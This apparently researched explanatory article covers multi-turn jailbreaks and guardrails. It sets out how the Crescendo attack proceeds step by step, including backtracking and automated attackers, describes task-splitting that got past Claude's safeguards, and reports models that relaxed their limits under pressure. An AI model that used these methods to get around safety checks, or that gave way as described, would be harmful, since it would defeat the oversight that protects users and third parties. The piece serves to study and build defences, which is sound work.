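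Safeguards helped less when models operated a computer through its screen. VentureBeat reported that 17.8% of single attack attempts on Opus 4.6, an earlier model, succeeded without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the figure was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These last two figures are almost certainly the shares of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked, because they match 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later computer-use test also has 14 scenarios.

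Opus 4.8 failed in 7 of the 14 scenarios without safeguards and in 8 with them, although the probes lowered the share of attempts that succeeded from 7.1% to 5.1%. Opus 5 failed in one scenario either way. In this setting, the probes slowed a persistent attacker but did not reliably stop one. This test had no check on outgoing actions.

### Why fifteen attempts are not fifteen times as dangerous

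If each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

On Gray Swan's broader injection test, a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. The formula predicts a 3.0% success rate after fifteen attempts, but Anthropic reports 2.0%. For Opus 4.8, a single-attempt rate of 0.5% gives a prediction of 7.2%, and the reported figure is 5.5%. The gap is wider for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose single-attempt rate of 3.1% gives a prediction of 38%, compared with a reported 20%.

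Rounding explains some of the gap for Opus 5. A rate shown as 0.2% could be as low as 0.15%, which would give a prediction of 2.2%. The rest probably arises because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose each attempt has a 6% chance of success in one scenario out of thirty and never succeeds in the other twenty-nine. The average success rate for a single attempt is then 0.2%. After fifteen attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 60% in the vulnerable scenario and still zero in the others, so the average is 2.0%.

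Whenever the probability varies between scenarios, the average result after several attempts is lower than the formula gives for the average probability. This is because further attempts add nothing to the total in a scenario where an attack has already succeeded, and add little in a very safe one. An attacker who learns from each failure raises the result, but in these tests the differences between scenarios evidently had a larger effect.

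The computer-use test is an extreme case. Anthropic's attacker made 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 without safeguards, and about 15 succeeded, all in the same scenario. The success rate was 0.54% overall but about 7.5% in that scenario. A company can't tell from the published rate whether its agent works in similar conditions, where the risk is much higher than the average suggests, or in conditions where there may be almost none.

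### Actions that never reach the check

AlignmentCheck, MELON and CausalArmor all examine tool calls, but an agent can also act in other ways. Toyoda and colleagues replayed a fixed list of fifteen actions to measure how much several real controls examined. Seven of the actions were tool calls, and the other eight included writing files, starting programs, opening network connections and reading stored passwords.

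One set-up combined the agent's own permission checks with a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and its remote tools. It examined all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked. ActPlane, a control in the operating system's kernel, examined seven of those eight actions and blocked one, but it missed every tool call. Using both would have covered fourteen of the fifteen actions. Toyoda and colleagues counted an action as checked if the control received it, even if the control made the wrong decision.

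Adding a kernel control wouldn't compare these other actions with the user's request. If the agent pays the electrician by writing a short program that contacts the bank directly, a check on tool calls might receive only the command to run the program. The kernel control could detect a connection to the bank, but it wouldn't have the owner's request, so it couldn't distinguish a £240 payment to the electrician from a £900 payment to someone else.

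## Crescendo: reaching a refused answer by small steps

AlignmentCheck, MELON and CausalArmor all rely on the user's request to decide what an agent should be doing. That doesn't help when the user is the attacker and spreads a harmful request over several messages that each look innocent. In April 2024, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan of Microsoft described a simple attack of this kind, called Crescendo, in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*.

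### How the attack proceeds

The attacker opens with a general question about the subject, such as a student might ask, then asks for more about something in the model's answer. The attacker keeps asking the model to extend or rework what it has written, until it produces the text it would have refused to write at the start. Because these requests mostly refer to the model's own words, the attacker rarely has to name the goal.

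If the model refuses, the attacker deletes the last message and tries a different one, which researchers call backtracking. Some chat services make this easy by letting users edit earlier messages. Backtracking also hides the refused attempts from any guardrail that reads the whole conversation. To notice them, the service would have to keep its own record of deleted messages.

Russinovich and colleagues also automated the attack in a program called Crescendomation. One language model writes the messages, using the target's latest answer and summaries of the earlier ones, while other models judge whether the target has refused or the attack has succeeded. Researchers still use this method to generate test conversations. In *PsychoPass* (2026), for example, the attacker gets eight turns and two backtracks. The attack succeeds once a judge scores an answer at least 0.8 out of 1 for how fully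 it meets the goal.

### The results in 2024

The Microsoft researchers tried ten tasks on seven models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, working by hand and making at most four attempts per task. The tasks ranged from a rant full of swearing to a recipe for an illegal drug. The researchers succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations of task and model, failing only to get the drug recipe from Gemini Ultra.

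In the automated tests, GPT-4 served as both the attacker and the judges. Crescendomation ran ten times on each of 50 harmful requests, with up to ten turns per run. Against GPT-4, 56.2% of the runs succeeded, and 49 of the 50 requests succeeded at least once. Against Gemini Pro, 82.6% of the runs succeeded, and every request succeeded at least once. The best of the four rival methods averaged 40.0% on GPT-4 and 42.4% on Gemini Pro. Most tasks took fewer than five turns on average.

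The first judge sometimes recognized that an answer did what the attacker wanted but didn't count it as a success because the answer broke safety rules. The researchers added a second judge to check the first one's explanations and correct these verdicts, and they reviewed the highest-scoring answers by hand. They also ran the answers through moderation services from Google and Microsoft, but couldn't rely on these alone because neither had a category for misinformation.

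Google's Gemini chat service had an output filter, which activated in two of the ten successful attacks on Gemini Pro, the ones that produced the drug recipe and a sex scene. The researchers repeated both attacks through Google's developer interface, without the filter, and confirmed that the model itself had produced the requested content. They recorded no filter activation in the other eight attacks, including those that produced an extremist manifesto and an article calling vaccines unsafe.

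Russinovich and colleagues recommend filtering both input and output, but warn that misinformation is hard to identify and that replacing letters with symbols can disguise a word. They also advise designers to assume that the model will produce harmful text, whatever conversation led to it. This is a good reason to check the answer separately from the conversation.

But blocking an answer also gives the attacker information. Crescendomation treats a blocked answer like a refusal, so it deletes the question and writes another, up to ten times in a run. On some tasks it succeeded every time without retrying, but on harder ones it depended on retries. A service could therefore count how many answers it has blocked for each user, since ten blocks in an afternoon are more suspicious than one.

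### Why small steps work

Researchers have proposed three reasons why Crescendo works: each step is small, the model treats its own earlier text as accepted context, and safety training has mostly used single messages.

The best evidence on the first two comes from a test on Llama 2 70B, an open model whose probabilities the Microsoft researchers could read. They chose a mild task that the model would normally refuse, writing a paragraph that contained a particular swear word. The conversation had a broad question about swearing, a narrower one about that word, and then the request for the paragraph. Llama 2 tended to begin with "Sure" when it complied and "I" when it refused, so the researchers used the probabilities of these two words to estimate how likely it was to comply with the last message:

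| Messages sent | Chance of compliance with the last one |
|---|---|
| Narrow question only | 36.2% |
| Broad question, narrow question | 99.99% |
| Narrow question, request | 17.3% |
| Broad question, narrow question, request | 99.9% |
| Broad question, narrow question, request that names the word | under 1% |

Leaving out the broad question cut compliance with the final request from 99.9% to 17.3%, which supports the idea that small steps matter. In the last two rows, the model had already answered the same two questions, but one request referred to the word by pointing to the model's answer, while the other named it. Naming it nearly always led to a refusal, so the model's earlier answers were not enough by themselves. The attack also depended on the user not saying what the request was for.

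In a related test, the researchers added the model's previous answer to the context one sentence at a time. The chance of compliance rose to nearly 100%, even after they removed the most influential sentence. The exception was when the model had written a reminder that the word was controversial. This suggests that the accumulated text matters more than any one phrase. The same sentences might have worked as well in a user's message, so the test doesn't show that the model has to write the text itself. The evidence also comes from one old model and one mild task.

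Replaying a successful conversation on another model gives some further support. Many of the questions refer to answers the new model hasn't given, and the success rate dropped to almost zero on the hardest tasks. It stayed at 90% or more on easier tasks, such as writing a misleading political article.

The clearest evidence for the third explanation concerns a defence called circuit breakers, which trains a model so that its internal activity breaks down when it starts to produce harmful text. According to *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), circuit breakers had cut the average success rate of unfamiliar single-message attacks to 3.8%, but 54.2% of automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two figures come from different tests and the automated scorers' judgements of success didn't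 always match the researchers'.

In *THRD*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) found something similar with two defences designed for single messages. Both stopped the single-message attack AutoDAN every time. They then faced multi-turn attacks on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, using one set of harmful requests. When the defences checked each turn of a conversation separately, the X-Teaming attack still succeeded on 63.5% of the requests with one defence and 86.2% with the other. But another attack, Tempest, succeeded on fewer than 5% with either defence, so single-message defences do stop some multi-turn attacks.

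### Measuring each turn

The models in the Crescendo experiments are now very old. Newer studies that score every answer show that some models become safer as an attack continues, and that when a model does comply, it often does so almost immediately.

Sheoran and Hao (2026), in *MultiTurnPSB*, tested medical chatbots with 466 questions that invite dangerous or inappropriate answers, such as whether bleach is safe on a wound. Each conversation had four turns. The first message was the question itself, and GPT-4o-mini then wrote three more to pressure the chatbot, for example by claiming an emergency or medical training. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5 and counted 3 or more as unsafe. These are the shares of unsafe answers:

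| Model under attack | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.8% | 28.3% | 10.5% | 4.1% |

The two models gave unsafe answers about equally often at first, but by the fourth turn GPT-4.1-mini did so 19 times as often as Claude. The ratio is so large mainly because Claude's rate fell to 4.1%. Claude explicitly pointed out the manipulation in 0.9% of its first answers and 38.8% of its fourth answers.

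GPT-4.1-mini's rate rose almost entirely at the second turn, which doesn't fit gradual drift. About half of the attacker's second messages used no particular tactic and just restated the request. However, the worst answers, those with a score of 5, became more common over time, rising from 13 at the first turn to 23, 34 and finally 38.

Choosing the right tactics mattered more than wording them well. Follow-up messages written in advance raised GPT-4.1-mini's unsafe rate to 58.6% by the fourth turn. Rewording them to suit the model's answers, while keeping the same order of tactics, raised it to only 59.7%. An attacker free to choose its tactics raised it to 78.8%.

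Claude's resistance also depended on the attacker. When another copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the messages, the target's unsafe rate at the second turn was 49.4% instead of 28.3%. The attacking Claude increasingly refused to write attacks in later turns, including 54% of the fourth messages. Those turns are unusable because the program passed the refusals to the target as if they came from the user.

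*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in conversations of up to ten rounds. The attacker was a Llama model fine-tuned for the task, and three judge models scored how far each answer complied. The attack succeeded in four of the 15 conversations, three times in the first round. In the fourth, GPT-5.2 refused to write a phishing email, then complied when the attacker called it a security awareness exercise. In the other eleven, the models refused more firmly as the rounds went on. With only one conversation for each combination of model and goal, these results can't establish how any of the models usually behaves. The attacker also pursued its goal from the first message, so the experiment provides little evidence about attacks that start with harmless questions.

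The attacking model drifted too. In preliminary runs of 30 turns, it gradually gave up its goal after about 15 turns and copied the target's polite tone, thanking it for its "thoughtful insights". Owiredu-Ashley suggests that the target's courteous text dominated the context, and that the attacker, trained only on single-turn examples, had not learned to keep to its goal. Two of the explanations for Crescendo, accumulated context and single-message training, would therefore also explain how a harmful model becomes harmless. For the main experiment, Owiredu-Ashley cut the limit to ten rounds and told the attacker not to copy the target's tone.

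### Reasoning models that attack by themselves

Crescendomation needed examples of successful attacks and a program to manage each new one. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, gave four reasoning models only written instructions and a harmful goal. Each model then planned and held ten-turn conversations with nine target models, starting each conversation with "Hi!"

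For 68 of the 70 goals (97.14%), at least one conversation produced an answer with the highest harm score. This widely quoted figure covers all 36 pairs of attacker and target, so it isn't the success rate of a typical attack. At least one attacker succeeded on 90% of the goals against DeepSeek-V3, but on only two of the 70 (2.86%) against Claude 4 Sonnet. When the researchers sent the harmful requests directly, no target gave answers with the highest harm score to more than about 4% of them.

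As an attacker, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of the goals, but it sometimes recognised what it had obtained and stopped on ethical grounds. Qwen3 235B succeeded on only 12.86%, partly because it often revealed its plan to the target. It also sometimes lost track of its role and tried to prevent the attack. All these models are now old, but the experiment shows that a multi-turn attack no longer requires a skilled or patient person.

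### What developers report

In Anthropic's multi-turn tests, experts describe a simulated user's goals and tactics, and another Claude model writes that user's messages. A conversation passes only if every answer is appropriate. Without system instructions or other safeguards, Claude Fable 5.1 passed in 84% of conversations about child safety, compared with 99.90% of answers to single harmful requests on the subject. For suicide and self-harm, the figures were 60% and 99.30%.

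A conversation gives a model more chances to fail, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If every answer had an independent 99.3% chance of being safe, a conversation's chance of passing would fall to 60% only after about 73 answers, and to 74%, the top of Anthropic's margin of error, after about 43. Differences in the two tests' messages and grading may account for some of the gap, but the conversation itself probably has an effect too.

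Anthropic's reviewers found that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. It did worse than its predecessor in conversations about surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. The system instructions in Anthropic's chat app greatly raised the pass rate, to 100% for child safety and 94% for self-harm. Claude Opus 5 shows much the same pattern. Anthropic reports that its pass rates rose from 86% to 99% and from 69% to 90%, and that it was most likely to fail when the user presented a request as fiction, role-play or a mock-up.

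OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which automated attackers adapt over several turns and the model passes only if it resists all of a given number of attempts. GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models, without the classifiers that OpenAI adds in its products. OpenAI did not use these attackers in the model's training and says they differ considerably from those it did use. This suggests that training can improve resistance to multi-turn attacks in general, as one would expect if the weakness came partly from training on single messages.

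### One harmful answer, or harm in pieces

Most of these experiments count an attack as successful when the model gives an openly harmful answer. An output guardrail can catch such an answer without seeing the conversation that led to it. The small steps may have weakened the model's resistance, but they don't affect a separate check that reads only the final answer. GPT-4, acting as a judge, recognised harmful answers that GPT-4 had written as the target, but the judge was given the attacker's goal, which a real guardrail would not have. The judge in the medical study is a closer comparison because it received a safety policy, the latest message and the answer, as an exchange classifier might. A check with the same inputs could therefore have caught every answer that this judge marked as unsafe.

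Some harmful final answers are harder to recognise than others. A drug recipe is dangerous whoever asks for it, but a misleading article about vaccines can look like an ordinary opinion piece. The cold letter to the neighbour is recognisable as a threat only if the reader knows that the man has been watching her.

Harm can also build up over several answers without any one of them being openly harmful. Suppose the man never asks for a letter. The assistant turns his notes about his neighbour's car into a table, looks up the times of an evening class, and works out how long the drive home takes. These are everyday requests, and a guardrail that checks one answer at a time would have no reason to block any of them. But he can work out from the answers together when she will be away and when she will return. Success rates from experiments that judge each answer separately leave out this kind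 of harm. Ma and colleagues observed that a single partly helpful answer is rarely a violation by itself, and found that over 70% of multi-turn attacks could be detected only from the second turn on.

Developers have begun to test for this. In one of Anthropic's newer tests, a simulated user seeks help with a campaign to influence public opinion, gradually revealing a deceptive purpose while asking for ordinary-looking work such as fixing code or sorting posts. The model fails if it gives even partial help. In one case, it helped with the campaign's legitimate messages but refused to plan the posting schedule or invent the account histories that would have made the accounts look independent. OpenAI tests models on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the danger usually isn't clear from any single message, and reports that GPT-6 Astra handles them much better than earlier models.

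Professional testers have also deliberately split harmful tasks into smaller requests. The company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Claude Fable 5.1, with its safeguards on, to reproduce attacks on known software flaws. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the goal. In ten sessions, the testers divided the work into defensive or educational requests that Anthropic's rules allow, without telling the model what the requests were for. Six sessions produced no working attack. In the other four, the testers got one only with the help of a weaker model, which in three cases assembled it from Fable 5.1's harmless-looking answers.

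Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1, so the harm may have been small. But in the fourth case the testers asked for some of the parts in separate, new conversations, and even a guardrail that checked each one in full would have found only an ordinary programming task.

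## Detectors that score the whole conversation

A check needs some memory of earlier turns to connect harmless-looking requests like those about the neighbour's car and her evening class. Methods range from rereading the whole dialogue every time to keeping a single running number. Some detectors read only the user's messages, while others also read the model's answers. Only a detector that examines the latest answer is an output guardrail in the strict sense.

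### Rereading the dialogue after every answer

The simplest method is to give a guard model the entire conversation. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) did this with Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's guard model. After each answer, the guard received the full dialogue, with instructions to consider where the user's requests were heading, and labelled the latest answer safe or unsafe. The system, a strict output guardrail, replaced unsafe answers with a refusal.

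Miah and colleagues used it to protect a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from seven automated multi-turn attacks, each with the same 120 harmful goals. They also tested their own defence, TRACE. These are the shares of goals that each attack reached:

| Attack | No defence | Llama Guard 3 | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Attacks | 98.3% | 94.2% | 21.7% |
| X-Teaming | 90.8% | 89.2% | 20.8% |
| ICON | 86.7% | 70.0% | 1.7% |
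| Foot-in-the-Door | 80.8% | 25.8% | 20.0% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 49.1% | 14.2% |
| AMA | 48.3% | 36.5% | 19.2% |
| ActorAttack | 45.0% | 20.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | 74.9% | 55.1% | 14.5% |

Llama Guard 3 stopped most Foot-in-the-Door attacks but made almost no difference to X-Teaming or Chain-of-Attacks. Each attack had several attempts at each goal, so the guard had to catch every attempt to stop the attack. Each attack also came with its own judge of success, so some apparent misses may be due to the judge and the guard using different definitions of harm. The guard was given changed instructions but not retrained, so one trained on long conversations might do better.

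The guard only slightly reduced the share of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects that the model fully answered, from 93.0% to 90.3%. But these prompts were single messages, so they don't show how often the guard would interrupt a long harmless conversation.

TRACE did much better. It is a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to write an assessment of the conversation before each answer, so it isn't a separate check. The model lists signs of manipulation, such as gradual escalation, and makes the best case for both a harmless and a hostile reading of the user's intent. It scores both readings, then decides whether to answer fully, answer cautiously or decline. During attacks, it answered fully in 97% of first turns and declined in 76% of seventh turns. Miah and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who manipulates the assessment may get the answer as well, because the same model writes both.

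Rereading everything gets expensive. If all turns are equally long, a guard that rereads a 20-turn conversation after every turn processes 210 turns of text instead of 20. The extra text can also make its verdicts worse. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, gave four language models either the full conversation or only its last five turns. They measured the results with the F1 score, which combines recall (the share of attacks detected) with precision (the share of alarms that are real):

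F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Llama Guard 4 scored 0.51 with five turns and 0.42 with the full conversation. Two other models also did worse with the full conversation, and one did equally well with both. Albrethsen and colleagues think harmless turns dilute the signs of an attack. A five-turn window is weak against an attacker who spreads the requests over more than five turns.

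### A running score

It is cheaper to score each turn once and carry the total forward. Suppose a classifier gives turn *t* a risk score *s*(*t*) between 0 and 1, and the detector computes

*r*(*t*) = 0.8 *r*(*t* − 1) + *s*(*t*)

The detector keeps 80% of the old total, adds the new score, and raises an alarm if the result is above 0.8. Here are two invented conversations, one an attack that gradually escalates and the other a nurse's questions about medicine doses:

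| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack: turn score | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | | | |
| Attack: running score | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.72 | **0.97** | 1.23 | | | |
| Nurse: turn score | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Nurse: running score | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.79 | **0.83** |

No turn of the attack scores above 0.45, but the running score passes the alarm threshold of 0.8 at the fourth turn. The nurse's conversation also sets off the alarm at the eighth turn, although nothing in it has changed since the first. With a constant turn score *s*, the running score approaches 5*s*, so any conversation whose turns all score above 0.16 will set off the alarm if it lasts long enough.

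Raising the threshold to 1 would avoid flagging the nurse's conversation and still catch the attack only one turn later. But a harmless conversation that scored 0.25 throughout would still set off the alarm at the eighth turn. Averaging the turn scores would remove the effect of length, but an average can't exceed the highest single score, so this attack would never get above 0.45. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) argues that weighted averages are fundamentally unsuitable for this task. Its own formula adds the highest risk in any turn, a measure of how persistent the risk is, and the variety of risks that appear. The formula detected 90.8% of 588 attacks, with a false alarm rate of 1.20% on 10,066 harmless conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats.

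A detector can also look for a rising trend, which the attack has and the nurse's turn scores don't. Ma and colleagues add a penalty when risk climbs over three consecutive turns. Once their defence has refused a request, it also refuses every later request in that conversation. This prevents an attacker from rewording the request until it works, but after a false alarm, a harmless user has to start a new conversation to get more help.

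*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) presents a score built from three measures: how far the conversation has moved from its opening subject, how much sensitive information the answers have revealed about particular people and organisations, and whether refusals are becoming less frequent. The default weights are 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20. The system counts as an output guardrail because it reads the answers as well as the user's messages and can flag a conversation. However, it usually leaves the latest answer in place and responds with a warning or stricter settings for later turns.

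To test it, Mishra and colleagues generated 1,200 conversations with eight user messages each, pairing attacks with harmless conversations on the same topics. When they set the threshold to catch 90% of the attacks, the weighted score also flagged two-thirds of the harmless conversations. It did worst on attacks that gather facts about a person. The harmless versions discussed historical figures such as Marie Curie, and the system found more names and places in them than in the attacks, whose targets were fictional.

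The same weighted score had looked nearly perfect on an older public dataset, with an AUROC of 0.9999. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen conversation from the comparison group, so guessing gives 0.5. But every gradual attack in that dataset had three user messages and every other conversation had one, so counting messages was enough to separate them perfectly. When Mishra and colleagues compared the attacks with ordinary chats that also had three user messages, the AUROC fell to 0.083. Most of the ordinary chats scored higher than the attacks because people often change the subject, which the system treats as a warning sign.

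### Learning what to remember

The running score always keeps 80% of the past, whatever the new message contains. Albrethsen and colleagues' detector, DeepContext, learns how much to keep. A small language model converts each user message into a vector, and a recurrent network uses it to update a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the conversation so far:

*h*(*t*) = (1 − *z*) *h*(*t* − 1) + *z* *h̃*(*t*)

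The network calculates a proposed new state, *h̃*(*t*), from the latest message and the old state. It also calculates *z*, a value between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old state to replace. Each number in the state has its own *z*, so the network can learn to retain signs of an attack through several turns of small talk. A final classifier receives both the state and the latest message, so it can still detect an openly harmful message after a long harmless conversation.

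DeepContext screens only the user's messages, taking earlier ones into account. It can flag a conversation before the model answers, but it may misinterpret a message that refers to an earlier answer, as most messages in a Crescendo attack do.

DeepContext was trained on 437,058 conversations, about a fifth of them malicious, and tested on 210 attacks and 800 harmless conversations. It detected 83% of the attacks, and 86% of the conversations it flagged were attacks. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 28 of the harmless conversations, or 3.5%. Its F1 score was 0.84, compared with 0.67 for the next best detectors. It took 19 milliseconds per turn, compared with 43 for Llama Guard 4, and detected attacks after 4.24 turns on average.

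The test may somewhat overstate the detector's performance. Three of the ten sources of test conversations also supplied training data, although the conversations were different. The attacks were also longer, with a median of seven turns compared with four for the harmless conversations, so a detector could do fairly well by flagging long conversations.

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector developed at the security company Zscaler. One network encodes each turn separately, producing a summary vector for the turn and a vector for every token. A second network then compares the summaries of all the turns with one another and can also use the vectors for individual tokens.

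Encoding the turns separately saves a great deal of computation. A standard language model compares every token with every other token, so 24 turns of 256 tokens each would need about 37.7 million comparisons per layer. Separate encoding needs about 1.6 million, and the second network adds relatively few.

On 14,038 conversations, the detector reached an F1 score of 0.9394. It detected 92.1% of the attacks with a false alarm rate of 2.8%, compared with 78.3% and 5.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. When the researchers replaced the second network with a plain average of the turn summaries, detection dropped to 75.6%. The average ignores the order of the turns and weights them equally, so a few suspicious turns have little effect.

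Hu and colleagues' detector reads both sides of the conversation but discards the final answer before making its decision. It therefore isn't strictly an output guardrail, and it can take a harmful answer into account only after the user sends another message. It also cuts off every turn after 256 tokens, or roughly 190 English words. Assistants often write longer answers than that, so the detector could miss harmful text after the cutoff. In conversations of more than 24 turns, it drops the oldest turns.

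None of these detectors carries its memory into a new conversation, which OpenAI has tried to do in ChatGPT with safety summaries.

### Ninety-four real alarms and ten thousand false ones

In Hu and colleagues' test, the detector had an F1 score of 0.9394, and 95.9% of its alarms were real. But 41.7% of the test conversations were attacks. Attacks are far rarer in ordinary use, so a much smaller share of alarms would be real there than the F1 score might suggest.

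Suppose a service handles a million conversations, 100 of which are attacks. A detector with a 94% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate catches 94 attacks and wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless conversations. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. In general, if *p* is the share of conversations that are attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

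At the rates Hu and colleagues measured, the same million conversations would produce 92 real alarms and about 28,000 false ones. The share of alarms that are real would fall from 96% in the test to 0.3%, even though the detector's error rates would be the same.

Attacks may occur in roughly one in 10,000 conversations. Mishra and colleagues searched 200,000 English conversations from WildChat and found 59 that gradually escalated, judging by the collection's moderation labels. That is about 3 in 10,000, although the labels may have missed some.

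When attacks are this rare, reducing false alarms helps more than detecting a few more attacks. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) shows this for a defence that stops 90% of attacks when one interaction in a thousand is an attack. Cutting its false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the share of its interventions that are justified from 8.3% to 47.4%. The paper also suggests checking only at important moments, such as before a large payment, where attacks make up a larger share of what the defence examines.

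Ten thousand false alarms could still be acceptable if each one does little harm. Blocking every flagged conversation would interrupt one harmless conversation in a hundred, but an alarm could instead trigger a slower, more careful check. If that second check had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, 88 real alarms and 100 false ones would remain. In practice, the two checks would probably tend to flag the same harmless conversations, so the second would remove fewer false alarms.

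Sheoran and Hao tested a gentler response in their medical study. A classifier read each user message with the conversation so far and assigned it to one of five medical risks or labelled it harmless. If it found a risk, the system added a note to the message with the name of the risk and instructions for the chatbot. This was also input screening, because the classifier did not inspect the chatbot's answer.

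The notes cut the share of GPT-4.1-mini's fourth answers that were unsafe from 78.8% to 26.6%, although 46.1% of its second answers were still unsafe. The notes helped even though the classifier became less accurate as the conversations went on, choosing the right category for 95.5% of first messages but only 48.5% of fourth messages. In most of its mistakes, it confused one risk with another, and a note about the wrong risk still seems to have made the chatbot's answers safer.

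The classifier also flagged 45 of 100 harmless prompts, while a version using Claude Sonnet flagged 16. The prompts came from XSTest, a set of safe questions that look like dangerous ones, so the rate for everyday questions would probably be lower. Sheoran and Hao still consider 45% unacceptable for clinical use. A mistaken note does less damage than a mistaken refusal because the chatbot can still answer, but the study did not measure how the notes affected answers to harmless questions. It also measured false alarms only on single messages, so it doesn't show whether they become more common as a harmless conversation gets longer.

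### From synthetic attacks to real traffic

Most of the attacks in these tests came from language models or templates, and a detector can learn quirks of such text that real attacks lack. Mishra and colleagues found clear evidence of this with CRA-Net, a small recurrent network that replaced their weighted score. It had an AUROC of 0.993 on their first set of generated conversations. They then had GPT-4o-mini reword the templates without changing the structure of the attacks, and a newly trained CRA-Net scored 0.829, which shows that part of the original success had come from recognising stock phrases.

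A modified training method that discouraged the network from learning features specific to one type of attack gave 0.919 with both sets of wording. New types of attack remained difficult. When the original CRA-Net was trained on four types and tested on a fifth, its average AUROC was 0.628. It scored 0.339, worse than guessing, on attacks that split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, where a check most needs memory of earlier turns.

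The researchers also tested CRA-Net on 750 attacks that they describe as written by people, and on 222 ordinary chats of the same length, none of which were in its training data. Its AUROC was 0.919, so it still ranked the conversations fairly well. But the scores had shifted, and at the threshold chosen on synthetic conversations, CRA-Net caught only 20.7% of these attacks, with a false alarm rate of 1.8%.

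A threshold can also be so low that the detector flags harmless conversations. In a larger version of the benchmark, a threshold of 0.476, chosen to catch 90% of synthetic attacks, made the modified CRA-Net flag all 1,000 ordinary chats in a sample from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had shared. Raising the threshold to 0.492 removed every false alarm, and the detector still caught all the synthetic attacks in the test. Mishra and colleagues recommend using ordinary chats to set thresholds in this way. However, they chose the higher threshold using the same 1,000 chats on which they reported zero false alarms, and the margin is so narrow that a slight change in how people use the service could bring the false alarms back.

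Established guard models also gave inconsistent results. A small version of Llama Guard 3 fell from an AUROC of 0.996 on the synthetic conversations to 0.695 on the attacks described as human-written, while the smallest Qwen3Guard stayed at 0.997. In Albrethsen and colleagues' test, a much larger Qwen3Guard detected only 36% of attacks. A company could reach opposite conclusions about Qwen3Guard depending on which paper it relied on.

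A detector's measured performance also depends on the harmless conversations in the test. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one detector wrongly flagged 11.8% of ordinary agent tasks but 38.7% of harmless tasks chosen to be difficult. Its AUROC was 0.879, but if one task in a thousand were an attack, only 0.4% of its alarms would be correct. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of detectors that use a model's internal activity, recommends setting thresholds on realistic user traffic and reporting the detection rate for each type of attack at a strict limit on false alarms.

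Companies can measure false alarms on their own traffic because nearly all of it is harmless. Measuring detection is harder because it requires a large collection of correctly identified real attacks. Mishra and colleagues tested CRA-Net on the 59 escalating conversations from WildChat but considered the sample too small to support any conclusion.

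## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: reading the answer together with the question

A company that sees too few real attacks to test its guardrail can pay people to attack the guardrail, as Anthropic has done on a large scale with its Constitutional Classifiers. These guard models stop Claude from helping users make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The 2025 version checked the question and the answer separately, but its January 2026 successor checks them together.

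### Written rules and generated examples

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content the system should allow and forbid. Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Listing the allowed content helps limit false alarms because the classifier also learns what harmless questions on the same subject look like.

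A language model trained only to be helpful then wrote questions covering the rules, with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers translated and paraphrased these examples and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks. An automated attacker supplied more examples, including attacks spread over several turns. To cover a new danger, the researchers could edit the rules and generate new training data instead of waiting for real cases.

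They trained two classifiers on this material, one that read the user's input and one that read only the answer. After every token, the second classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold. Harmless answers could still appear word by word.

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most or all of the forbidden questions in a field. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype. None got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One apparent success was due to a programming error that sent participants up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. As with SearchLeak's late check, text went out before it was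 blocked.

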